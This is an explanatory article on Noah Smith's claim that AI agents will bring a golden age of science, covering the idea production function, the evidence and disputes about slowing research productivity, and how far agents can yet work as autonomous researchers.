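# Noah Smith's argument that AI will bring a golden age of science

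## What Smith claims and the ideas the claim rests on

In his essay *A golden age of science is coming*, the American economist and blogger Noah Smith argues that science had come to need more highly trained people than the world could supply, that artificial intelligence (AI) removes this shortage, and that the next few decades will therefore probably be an exceptional time for discovery. The essay appeared on 29 October 2026 in his newsletter, Noahpinion, and the news site Asia Times reprinted it the next day as *Love it or loathe it, AI is birthing a golden age of science*.

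Smith's argument is mostly economic. He treats discovery as a product whose main input is researchers, and asks what happens when that input is no longer scarce.

### The argument in order

Smith begins with the pessimism about science of a few years ago. He traces it partly to papers such as "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and to John Horgan's 1996 book *The End of Science*. The pessimists thought that the universe holds a limited number of insights and that people had already found the easy ones. Smith quotes the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who remarked that nobody can establish the system of the world twice. If the pessimists are right, societies have to put ever more people into research just to keep a fraction of the old pace of discovery.

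Smith then gives signs that AI is changing this. He cites a lecture by Jack Clark, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks progress has accelerated across different parts of science over the last two years, and announcements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about drugs, fusion reactors and quantum computing. He discounts them as "very minor, preliminary efforts". Much of the drug work is still preclinical, meaning it hasn't been tested on people. So the forecast doesn't really depend on the announcements. Smith's reasons for expecting a speedup would stand even if half of the announcements came to nothing, but they would need separate support even if all of them succeeded.

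Smith's main reason is that AI could increase the number of researchers. A country can get more scientists by sending more people to graduate school, but the ablest tend to go into research first, so Smith expects a tenfold expansion to lower their average ability. He cites an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that this effect has already cut average researcher ability in the United States by 37% to 53%. Low birth rates further limit the supply of human researchers. AI agents (AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as code or laboratory software) don't have these limits. If an agent can work as an autonomous researcher, anyone who wants more researchers can build more chips and data centers.

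Smith's argument depends heavily on that "if", but in another respect he assumes less about agents than many AI forecasters do. People disagree about whether an agent swarm, a large number of agents working in parallel, can solve a single hard problem much faster than a few agents can. Smith's argument doesn't require this, because agents that gain nothing from working together can still work on many different questions at once.

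Smith also thinks AI "annihilates" the constraint of training time. A human scientist needs decades of education and then further years to reach the frontier of a field. Economists call this growing load the burden of knowledge, and many suspect it is one reason ideas have become harder to find. In Smith's view, a model can take in a whole literature very quickly, identify the frontier for human scientists, and switch to a new line of research more easily than a person can. Scientific advances then raise gross domestic product (GDP), and higher GDP frees more resources to invest, in what Smith calls a self-reinforcing economic cycle.

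In the subtitle, Smith also claims that AI can do things human researchers cannot do even in groups. This goes beyond having more agents and faster training, which could simply mean more of the work people already do. Smith's earlier Noahpinion essay, *Superintelligence is already here, today*, describes abilities that people lack. He writes that an AI can read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extract many of its basic conclusions, and that it can be an expert in every complex subject at the same time. He attributes these abilities to the combination of roughly human-level reasoning with the speed and memory that computers have long had. He allows that AI may never get much better than thoughtful people at judgement and intuition.

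A large group of specialists could do the same only if one of them happened to know both of the fields involved. Marian Kechlibar, a reader of that earlier essay, offered an example from mathematics. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on Gerhard Frey's observation that if the theorem were false, one could construct a strange object (a non-modular elliptic curve) that belongs to a distant part of the subject. Somebody has to notice such a connection, and mathematicians now specialize so narrowly that few of them know what is going on even in neighbouring fields.

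### The idea production function

Economists who study growth often link research to technology with a formula, the idea production function. A common version is:

growth of A = d × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and the left-hand side is its growth rate, say 1% a year. S is the number of effective researchers, which economists usually calculate by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. A laboratory that spends $300 million where such workers earn $150,000 counts as 2,000 researchers, however many people it employs. Smith extends the term to AI agents. The constant d stands for everything else that affects how well research goes, such as instruments and funding rules.

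The exponent λ (lambda) measures losses from duplicated effort. At λ = 1, researchers never duplicate each other's work, and twice as many of them produce twice the growth. At λ = 0.5, twice as many produce only about 1.4 times the growth, because some of them are working toward the same results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. At β = 0, they get no harder to find. At β = 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once technology has doubled.

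Paul Romer won the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for a growth model that amounts to setting λ to 1 and β to 0, so that growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, admires the model but says that postwar American data completely reject this prediction. Productivity grows more slowly now than in the 1950s and 1960s, although research has expanded, so research productivity, the growth per unit of research effort, has fallen. Ritter describes two rival explanations. The White House science office appears to blame institutional problems at funding agencies and universities, which would lower d in the formula. Many economists think discoveries have become harder to make, an effect measured by β.

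If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. Steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising, and the growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of S.

Suppose technology has been growing at 1% a year, λ is 0.5, and the number of researchers jumps tenfold and then stays constant. Growth rises to about 3.2%, then declines because each advance makes the next one harder. It takes about 68 years to fall back to 1% if β is 1, and about 23 years if β is 3. So even a huge one-off increase in researchers produces a boom of only a few decades. Smith has a continuing increase in mind, because companies can keep building data centers. The boom can then last as long as the number of agents grows fast enough.

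Smith's mechanisms act on different parts of the formula. More agents raise S, and the economic cycle makes S rise along with A. Abilities that no human group has would show up in d. Faster training would lower the part of β that comes from how long people take to learn. The rest of β comes from nature. If the easy discoveries are gone, they are gone even for an agent that has read everything. The division of β between these two parts matters because raising S against a high β gives a burst of growth, while lowering β improves the prospects for long-run growth.

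Counting agents as extra researchers is also only one way to model AI's effect on research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model AI as the latest form of an automation process that has been running for at least 200 years, and ask what changes when automation reaches the production of ideas as well as goods. In this view, AI takes over research task by task. As the automated tasks get faster, the tasks left to people can become a bottleneck that sets the pace of the whole process.

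### Smith's hedges

Smith does not estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, and thinks it is much too soon to try. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, and economists use it to measure A. They cannot observe it directly, so they calculate how much of the growth in output the extra labour and capital explain, and attribute the rest to technology. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% in a year, hours worked grow by 1%, and a third of national income goes to the owners of capital. Capital then explains 1 percentage point of the growth in output and labour about 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 for total factor productivity.

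This figure is a slow and imprecise measure of science. A new theorem may never affect it, a new drug can affect it only after patients have taken the drug and gone back to work, and better management can raise it without any discovery. Smith's hedge therefore concedes quite a lot, because he forecasts discoveries but leaves open how much the economy will respond. Discoveries and economic growth can diverge widely, as Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. Yet for the next 10 to 15 years they consider GDP growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

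Smith also grants that the golden age might not last, because AI might run into diminishing returns, a caveat Asia Times put in its subtitle. These diminishing returns are again β in the formula. Research on AI can have them too, and Smith took up that debate three weeks later in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam had argued on Noahpinion that each further gain in AI capability should speed up automated research less, and that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas had estimated that ideas in AI research, too, are probably getting harder to find. Smith counters with a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic.

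*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models the feedback loops by which AI speeds up AI research. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, where each link's strength is how much a 1% improvement at one step raises the next. In a rough calculation with existing data, the loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they appear to be getting stronger. Smith's forecast can still hold, because if agents are good enough to do research at all, more chips mean more researchers even when the agents improve slowly. The forecast would be more doubtful if today's agents had to improve a lot before they could work alone.

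Within hours of publication, Smith added a note to the essay with another condition, that human civilization survives. He wrote that a golden age of science could easily turn into one of bioterrorism. In Smith and Naam (2026), *AI biosecurity*, published on 4 December, Smith calls AI biosecurity the most pressing and important issue facing the species. He reasons that viruses and bacteria kill people by accident as they spread, but a person with AI could design one to kill on purpose, and nobody can secure the human body as thoroughly as software. He accepts that AI will also help with vaccines and early warning. His optimism in October was about science and does not extend to AI as a whole.

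### Other forecasts

The heads of AI companies had been making similar predictions for some time. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects several of them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicts a "golden era for scientific discovery" in the next 10 years. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI to help fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover all of physics, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10. Smith, who says "probably" and allows a few decades, is less precise than Amodei and much more modest than Altman.

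FutureTech, a research group, describes itself as "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of these claims but accepts their direction, because the use of AI models across science has grown almost exponentially for well over a decade. Growth in use is weak evidence, since scientists may adopt a tool that saves them time without discovering any more than before. Researchers from the group later joined Google and Google DeepMind to look more closely. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini model, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial demand for checking what AI produces. These reports fit Smith's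 view that AI increases research effort, but give a reason to doubt that it increases finished results. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and the three lead researchers work at Google or Google DeepMind. Imas also co-wrote the assessments with Moll on growth and with Garicano on AI research, so these three guarded assessments are not fully independent of one another.

In the earlier Noahpinion essay, Smith wrote that it was not yet clear whether AI was supercharging science, because publications had risen sharply but a lot of the new material seemed to be of low quality. By October he saw signs of a speedup.

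## The evidence that science was slowing down

Smith draws the pessimists' case from three academic papers and John Horgan's book. The papers cover how much growth a given research effort produces, how far new work displaces older work, and how a field's size affects it. Horgan's book predates them and contains the simplest version of the idea.

### The end of big discoveries

Horgan, a science journalist, argued in 1996 that scientists had already made the great discoveries, such as natural selection, relativity and quantum mechanics, and that their successors would mostly fill in details. Lagrange had made a similar point about Newton, whom he called lucky because there was only one system of the world to discover.

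Lagrange's own example counts against this view, because Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915, about a century after Lagrange died. Horgan could answer that such replacements have to stop somewhere. Perhaps they do, but nobody can count the discoveries that remain, so we can't determine from data when they will stop.

In the idea production function, Horgan's claim would mean that A, the level of technology, has an upper limit. More researchers would reach that limit sooner but couldn't go past it. Economists usually make a weaker claim, that another advance is always possible but takes more research than the last one. Smith treats the two claims as one idea, but they have very different consequences for AI, because cheap researchers can do the extra research but can't raise a fixed limit.

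### Growth per researcher

The main evidence for rising costs comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They calculate research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of effective researchers working on it. They then test whether this ratio stays constant, as it does in Romer's model.

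Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That rate, roughly 35% a year, held for nearly half a century. To measure the effort behind it, Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, and divided the total by the wage of skilled workers. They used patents to estimate how much of the research spending at conglomerates such as IBM went to chips.

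Effort on this measure rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density kept growing at 35% a year, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. By 2014, a research workforce of the 1971 size would have needed about 36 years to double the density of a chip. Other ways of choosing whose budgets to count give falls between 8-fold and 26-fold.

Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise for crops, medicine and the whole American economy:

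| Technology and period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
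| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | – |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |

The crop figures count only research on seeds. If one adds research on pesticides and other crop protection, the fall for corn shrinks to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rises.

The medical results are less reliable. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues use a straightforward measure, comparing the number of new drugs that the US regulator approves with the industry's research spending. For cancer and heart disease, they estimate the years of life saved by falling death rates and divide by the number of scientific publications on the disease. The table counts only publications on clinical trials. In 1985 each of these publications on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 to just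 over one. But if researchers have started to report the same amount of work in more papers, measured productivity falls without any change in the research. The result also depends heavily on which publications they count. For all cancers together, research productivity fell 4.8-fold when measured against clinical-trial publications but only 1.2-fold when measured against all publications.

The productivity of cancer research also rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling, so ideas in a field can apparently get easier to find for a while.

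For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues compare the growth of total factor productivity with investment in research, software and other intellectual property. The ratio fell 41-fold, mostly because the number of effective researchers rose 23-fold. The slowdown in productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two. So "science was slowing down" mostly means that roughly the same growth needed far more researchers. Growth also weakened somewhat. According to Ritter, US output per person grew about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999, and 1.4% since 2000.

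The last column of the table gives β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as a technology advances. Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or 3.4 using their unrounded figures.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, despite the lower β for chips, because chips improved enormously in that time. A β of 0.2 means that each doubling of chip density makes further growth only about 15% harder, while the economy's β of 3.4 means that each doubling of its technology makes further growth more than ten times harder. Chip research became so expensive because people kept wanting better chips and paid for the researchers.

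### Objections to the calculation

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (2022), the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey accept the arithmetic and, using their own series for research spending, find a 38-fold fall between 1935 and 2005. But they dispute that this means researchers have become less productive.

Bloom and colleagues divide each period's growth by the same period's research, as if research took effect at once and its results lasted forever. But the standard models of agricultural research spread the effect of one year's spending over 35 or 50 years. Nothing happens at first, then farmers gradually adopt the new varieties, and finally the benefit fades to zero as pests adapt, the climate changes and better varieties arrive. A lot of agricultural research only keeps yields from falling.

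In these models, productivity depends on a stock of useful knowledge that wears out. Constant spending eventually only replaces what wears out, and growth stops. Steady growth requires spending that keeps rising, so growth per researcher falls every year even if every researcher adds as much to the stock as before. Alston and Pardey therefore doubt that the fall in growth per researcher can show that ideas are getting harder to find.

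This is a good objection to the paper's title, but it does little to support Smith's argument. In both models, a one-off increase in researchers produces a temporary boom, and lasting growth requires research to keep expanding. In Alston and Pardey's model, the benefits of a surge in agricultural research would also peak many years after the surge.

Economists also disagree about whether to measure growth in percentages. An OECD book on research productivity describes a case in which research effort stays constant while growth in crop yields slows from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas got harder to find. Others reply that the same effort still added the same amount of grain each year. A field that yields 100 bushels and gains 1.5 a year grows by 1.5%, but once it yields 150 bushels, the same gain is only 1%. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that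 a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The objection makes the decline that Bloom and colleagues found smaller but doesn't eliminate it. At 1.5% a year, American technology roughly tripled over the period, so the 41-fold fall becomes about 13-fold when measured in absolute gains per researcher. The objection doesn't affect the drug figures, which are counts of approvals rather than percentages.

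### Whether new work still displaces old work

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) use data on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents to measure whether later authors treat a piece of work as a new starting point or as an addition to what came before.

Their measure, the CD index, scores a paper using all the papers published in the next five years that cite it or any of the works in its reference list. A later paper that cites only the original paper counts as +1, because its author no longer needs the older work. One that cites both counts as −1, and one that cites only the older work counts as 0. The index is the average of these scores. If 50 later papers cite only the original, 30 cite both and 20 cite only the older work, the index is (50 − 30) / 100, or 0.2.

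Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of scientific papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. Taken at face value, this means that scientists went from regularly replacing earlier work to almost always extending it.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that the fall comes largely from bad data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Suppose 30% of the old papers in a database lack references and score 1, only 5% of the recent ones do, and every other paper scores 0. The average score then falls from 0.3 to 0.05 although the science hasn't changed.

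Park and colleagues' charts didn't show the problem, because a bug in their plotting software dropped the highest values. Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. When they removed these, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also looked up the originals for samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references.

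The researchers also shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references the same. The shuffled data showed almost the same decline, so the decline can appear even when citations carry no information about which papers displaced others.

Park's team replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline still appears even in the regression their critics designed to deal with missing references. They also say the critics' data contain three times more works without references than their own. The databases do differ in their share of papers with a score of 1, which is about 4% in the set Park's team used and 22% in the main alternative Holst and colleagues used.

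That difference could explain why the two teams' regressions disagree, but not why the decline also nearly vanishes in the original data once the top scores are removed. But for that test, Holst and colleagues couldn't separate faulty records from real ones in the original data on papers, so they removed every paper with a score of 1, including any that truly displaced all earlier work.

The reply's best argument is that other researchers have found a decline without using citations, for instance by studying the text of papers or how similar new products are to old ones. Park and colleagues had also examined word use in their first study, reasoning that a disruptive discovery should bring new vocabulary, and missing references cannot distort a count of words. Still, the original estimate of the decline's size is unreliable.

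Even if the average disruptiveness of patents did fall, breakthroughs may not have become rarer. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology. If inventors file ten times as many patents but produce only three times as many breakthroughs, the average falls while technology advances faster. Smith's forecast is about the amount of discovery, so the number of breakthroughs matters more to it than the average.

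### Crowded fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans explain how growth in the number of papers could slow a field's progress, because attention is limited. In a small field, people can read much of what is published, and a good new idea gains readers year by year. Nobody can read that much in a field that publishes tens of thousands of papers a year, so readers and reviewers rely on the papers everyone already knows, and authors cite those papers to show where their own work belongs. Meanwhile, so many new ideas compete that none holds attention long enough to catch on.

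Chu and Evans expected, and found in citation data, that as a field grows, its most-cited papers tend to remain the most cited, and a new paper becomes less likely ever to join them. But citations measure attention, so a field whose older, most-cited papers happen to be correct would look much the same as one that is stuck.

If Chu and Evans are right, adding researchers helps progress even less than the idea production function implies. The function can account for duplicated work, which makes the hundredth researcher less useful than the tenth. They argue that the hundredth researcher also makes it harder for the other 99 to get their ideas noticed.

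### Harder ideas or failing institutions

This evidence doesn't show why research productivity fell. Ritter notes that "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Bloom and colleagues, mainly establishes that science has slowed, despite its title. Research productivity would fall in the same way if the easy discoveries were gone, if researchers had to learn more before they could contribute, or if universities and funding agencies had started to waste researchers' time. Some people instead blame the markets that turn discoveries into products.

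Bloom and colleagues compared sales growth with research spending at 469 American firms over three decades. They found that research productivity fell 9-fold on average and rose in only about 12% of the firms. These firms largely choose their own projects and don't need a federal grant committee to approve them. So bad habits at funding agencies and universities, which the White House science office appears to blame, can hardly be the whole cause of the decline. Those habits could be part of it, since companies depend on academic science and hire university-trained people. Companies can also have their own institutional problems. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted their research toward defending their market position.

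Ritter also warns against concluding from the slowdown that research no longer pays. He cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal nondefense research adds $2 to $5 to GDP over the next three decades. Research in a field can still be one of the best uses of government money even after it has become much less productive per researcher.

How much AI can help depends on what caused the fall. The β of 3.4 is correct only if harder ideas caused all of it, and is too high if institutions also got worse. If the number of researchers permanently rises tenfold and no effort is lost to duplicated work, technology improves by a factor of 10^(1/β) by the time growth returns to its old rate. Technology therefore doubles if β is 3.4, and improves almost fourfold if institutions caused half of the fall, which would make β 1.7.

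It would therefore be better for Smith's argument if failing institutions caused the slowdown, provided that AI agents can work outside them. Agents inside them would reproduce their faults. If a funding agency prefers safe projects, a laboratory with a thousand agents will do safe projects faster. If universities promote people for the number of papers they publish, agents will help them publish more, and in the fields that Chu and Evans describe, the extra papers would make new ideas harder to notice. Adding researchers directly helps when ideas are harder to find, but fixing bad incentives and crowded fields requires changing how people choose projects and who, or what, reads the results.

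## More researchers: what adding AI agents does to the rate of discovery

### The limits on human researchers

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how far the average ability of American researchers has fallen. It uses a Roy model, a standard economic model of how people choose occupations. Each person has one level of ability in research and another in other work, and takes the job that pays more. Suppose three people could each earn $100,000 outside research, while research would pay them $200,000, $120,000 and $90,000. The first two become researchers. To attract the third, employers have to raise research pay by more than a ninth. The researchers' average ability, measured by what each would have earned in research at the old rates, then falls from $160,000 to about $137,000.

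Nobody can observe ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from the share of the labour force in research and from data on what individuals earn in different sectors. If all researchers earned about the same, they would probably be about equally able, and newcomers would hardly change the average. A wide spread in earnings suggests that newcomers are well below average in ability.

By this estimate, which Smith quotes, the average ability of American researchers is 37% to 53% lower than it was before the expansion. Earnings are an imperfect guide to ability, because a brilliant scientist who prefers a university post to a better-paid job will look less able than she is.

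The average ability of researchers falls only while the share of people in research is rising, so Ekerdt and Wu call this part of the decline in research productivity transitory. A decline caused by ideas getting harder to find would continue as long as technology advances.

Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find, which gives a β of 3.4. If researchers' ability fell by 37% to 53% over the same period, the 41-fold fall in productivity becomes a 19-fold to 26-fold fall per unit of ability, and β drops to between 2.7 and 3.0. Even this correction is probably too large, because the number of effective researchers is based on spending. A laboratory that hires weaker researchers at lower pay already counts as having fewer of them. Lower ability is a drawback of expanding research, but most of the decline remains after allowing for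 it.

On birth rates, Smith links to a paper by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, about how a shrinking population affects economic growth. In the usual growth models, people produce the ideas, so fewer people eventually means fewer new ideas. Jones shows that if the population keeps shrinking, knowledge approaches a ceiling and living standards stagnate. He calls this combination of a dwindling population and stagnant living standards the "Empty Planet".

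The idea production function gives the same result. Suppose technology is growing at 1% a year when the number of researchers starts to shrink by 1% a year. If λ is 1 and β is 3.4, technology will only ever rise by about another 55%. Even in Romer's model, where ideas never get harder to find, it levels off at about 2.7 times its starting level, because the shrinking workforce adds less each year.

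This happens slowly, because the world's population is still growing and countries can keep moving a larger share of their people into research for a long time. Over the few decades of Smith's forecast, the falling average ability of recruits probably matters more than the falling number of births.

### Agents in place of people

Neither limit applies to agents that can do a researcher's job, because companies can add them by building data centers. Smith doesn't spell out what happens to quality, but copies of a model are identical, so adding more doesn't lower their average ability.

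Identical copies of a model also have a disadvantage. They are likely to try the same approach to a question and miss the same things, while human researchers with different training may try different approaches. This overlap lowers λ, the exponent for duplicated work. If researchers already choose the most promising questions, extra agents will also have to work on less promising ones, however able they are.

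Spending on agents at AI companies gives a rough idea of how much research effort agents already supply. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days that comes to $150,000, or one extra effective researcher if skilled workers earn $150,000 a year. A tenth of the staff used more than $7,000 a day, equivalent to about 12 extra researchers each. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers now spend up to $23,000 a day.

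The agents are less impressive when measured by time. In mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Until June, their total running time was less than the human staff's total working time. Both measures track the amount of effort, not how much of it was useful.

### What ten times as many researchers would achieve

Suppose that an agent is as good a researcher as a person, and that agents permanently make the number of effective researchers ten times what it would otherwise have been. Without agents, technology would grow by 1% a year. The table uses a β of 3.4 and gives the growth rate after the increase and the level of technology relative to its level without agents.

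| Years after the increase | Growth, λ = 1 | Level of technology, λ = 1 | Growth, λ = 0.5 | Level of technology, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 3.2% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 1.46 | 1.9% | 1.15 |
| 20 | 1.8% | 1.65 | 1.5% | 1.24 |
| 30 | 1.5% | 1.75 | 1.3% | 1.29 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 1.87 | 1.1% | 1.35 |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 1.97 | 1.0% | 1.40 |

Growth falls back to 1% because each advance makes the next one harder. If no work is duplicated, technology eventually gains a factor of 10^(1/β), or 1.97 with β = 3.4. Duplication at λ = 0.5 halves the exponent, which reduces the gain to a factor of 1.40.

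The exact value of β doesn't change the eventual gains much. They are 2.1 and 1.45 when β is 3.1, and 2.3 and 1.5 when it is 2.7, the lowest value after correcting for researchers' ability.

So a tenfold increase in researchers makes technology about 40% to 100% better than it would have been. This gain happens only once, but if λ is 1, nearly half of it arrives in the first ten years, and people living through it could reasonably call it a golden age.

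For technology to grow by 3% a year indefinitely, the number of researchers would have to double about every 7 years if λ is 1, or about every 3.5 years if λ is 0.5. The number of human researchers could not keep doubling that fast for long.

The number of agents could grow fast enough, at least for a while. Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that use by OpenAI's researchers has recently grown far faster than even the harder case requires. A monthly doubling can't last, since it amounts to a 4,096-fold increase in a year. Once it ends, the number of agents can grow only as fast as companies build data centers and get more work out of each chip.

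### Whether agents can work alone

All this assumes that agents need no human help. If they do, the number of people limits the number of useful agents. Suppose each eight-hour task takes half an hour of a person's attention. Someone who does nothing else in an eight-hour day could supervise at most 16 agents. Agents would then multiply the human research workforce by a fixed number, which gives the one-time gain in the table. A lasting boom requires agents that work unsupervised or need less supervision every year.

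OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what agents write is high-level planning. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

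The agents are improving quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes estimates that OpenAI published in November. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied a lot by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users.

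OpenAI's method adds some uncertainty. For the September figures, an AI system decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Researchers also choose what to delegate. They may avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the success rate look too high, or give agents harder work as their trust grows, which would hide some of the improvement.

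A researcher who works alone must also be reliable, because an early mistake can ruin everything built on it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time on benchmarks with the length in real work, measured by the time a person would need. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. According to Naam, that is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes).

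Naam's explanation is that benchmarks use tasks with answers a computer can mark, and real research is messier. METR, which produces the best-known of these benchmarks, has its own doubts about measurement. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming more difficult to measure.

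Even so, the 12-minute figure makes the agents look worse than they are. Good human researchers don't succeed at 80% of what they try either, because some ideas are wrong. If an agent fails at half of its tasks, a company can run it again, as long as someone can easily recognize the failures. Otherwise, a person has to check everything.

AI research is also a favourable case, because nearly all of it happens on computers. If agents still need steady human direction there, they will probably need at least as much in a chemistry laboratory, though mathematics may be an exception. So Smith's condition that an agent can function as an autonomous researcher doesn't yet hold for most of science. But agents' unaided success roughly doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones.

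### Many agents on one problem

If this condition is met, the value of a million agents depends on what they work on. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that a swarm mostly helps by getting through many problems faster. The gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents rises, and may stop altogether.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a single agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 40, a 5% chance of solving each of another 20, and no chance of solving the remaining 40. One agent working through the list solves about 21. If ten agents each try every problem independently, together they solve about 48. A hundred agents solve about 60, and so do a thousand. Extra copies help only with problems the model has some chance of solving.

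The example favors swarms because it assumes that the attempts are independent, although copies of one model tend to share mistakes, and that somebody can tell which of a thousand answers is correct.

Naam compares experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions in studies that predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating pace. He counts the gain from using ten agents instead of one as one unit and extends each curve to a billion agents. At that scale, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than those the experiments suggest.

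The gap is less surprising than it sounds, because two curves that look similar for the first few agents can end up more than a thousand times apart. In the idea production function with λ at 0.5, going from one agent to a billion yields about 14,600 times the gain of going from one to ten. If each tenfold increase instead adds the same amount, the gain is only 9 times as large.

This also makes the extrapolation fragile. Naam's first chart covers up to 100 agents, and a billion agents is ten million times as many. He admits he has less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his estimates.

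Developers may also get better at making agents cooperate. In 2025 many multi-agent systems were ordinary models with elaborate instructions for dividing the work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this wouldn't last, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were hiring people to work on multi-agent systems. Agents trained to cooperate could split a problem into parts instead of attempting the whole problem a thousand times. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, so swarms may already be useful on at least some very hard problems.

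Some work has to happen in order, however well the agents cooperate. The idea production function doesn't account for this. If λ is 1, a century of work by 1,000 people counts the same as a year of work by 100,000, even though many later results depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that forecasts of explosive growth, which model how quickly technology supplies more research effort, also need to model how quickly it improves our ability to use so much effort at once. Epoch AI still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but finds its timing hard to predict.

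### Many agents on many problems

Smith's argument avoids most of these difficulties because he is content to have each agent work on a different question. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts are an example of what this can produce. Naam agrees with Smith that agents can solve many problems faster.

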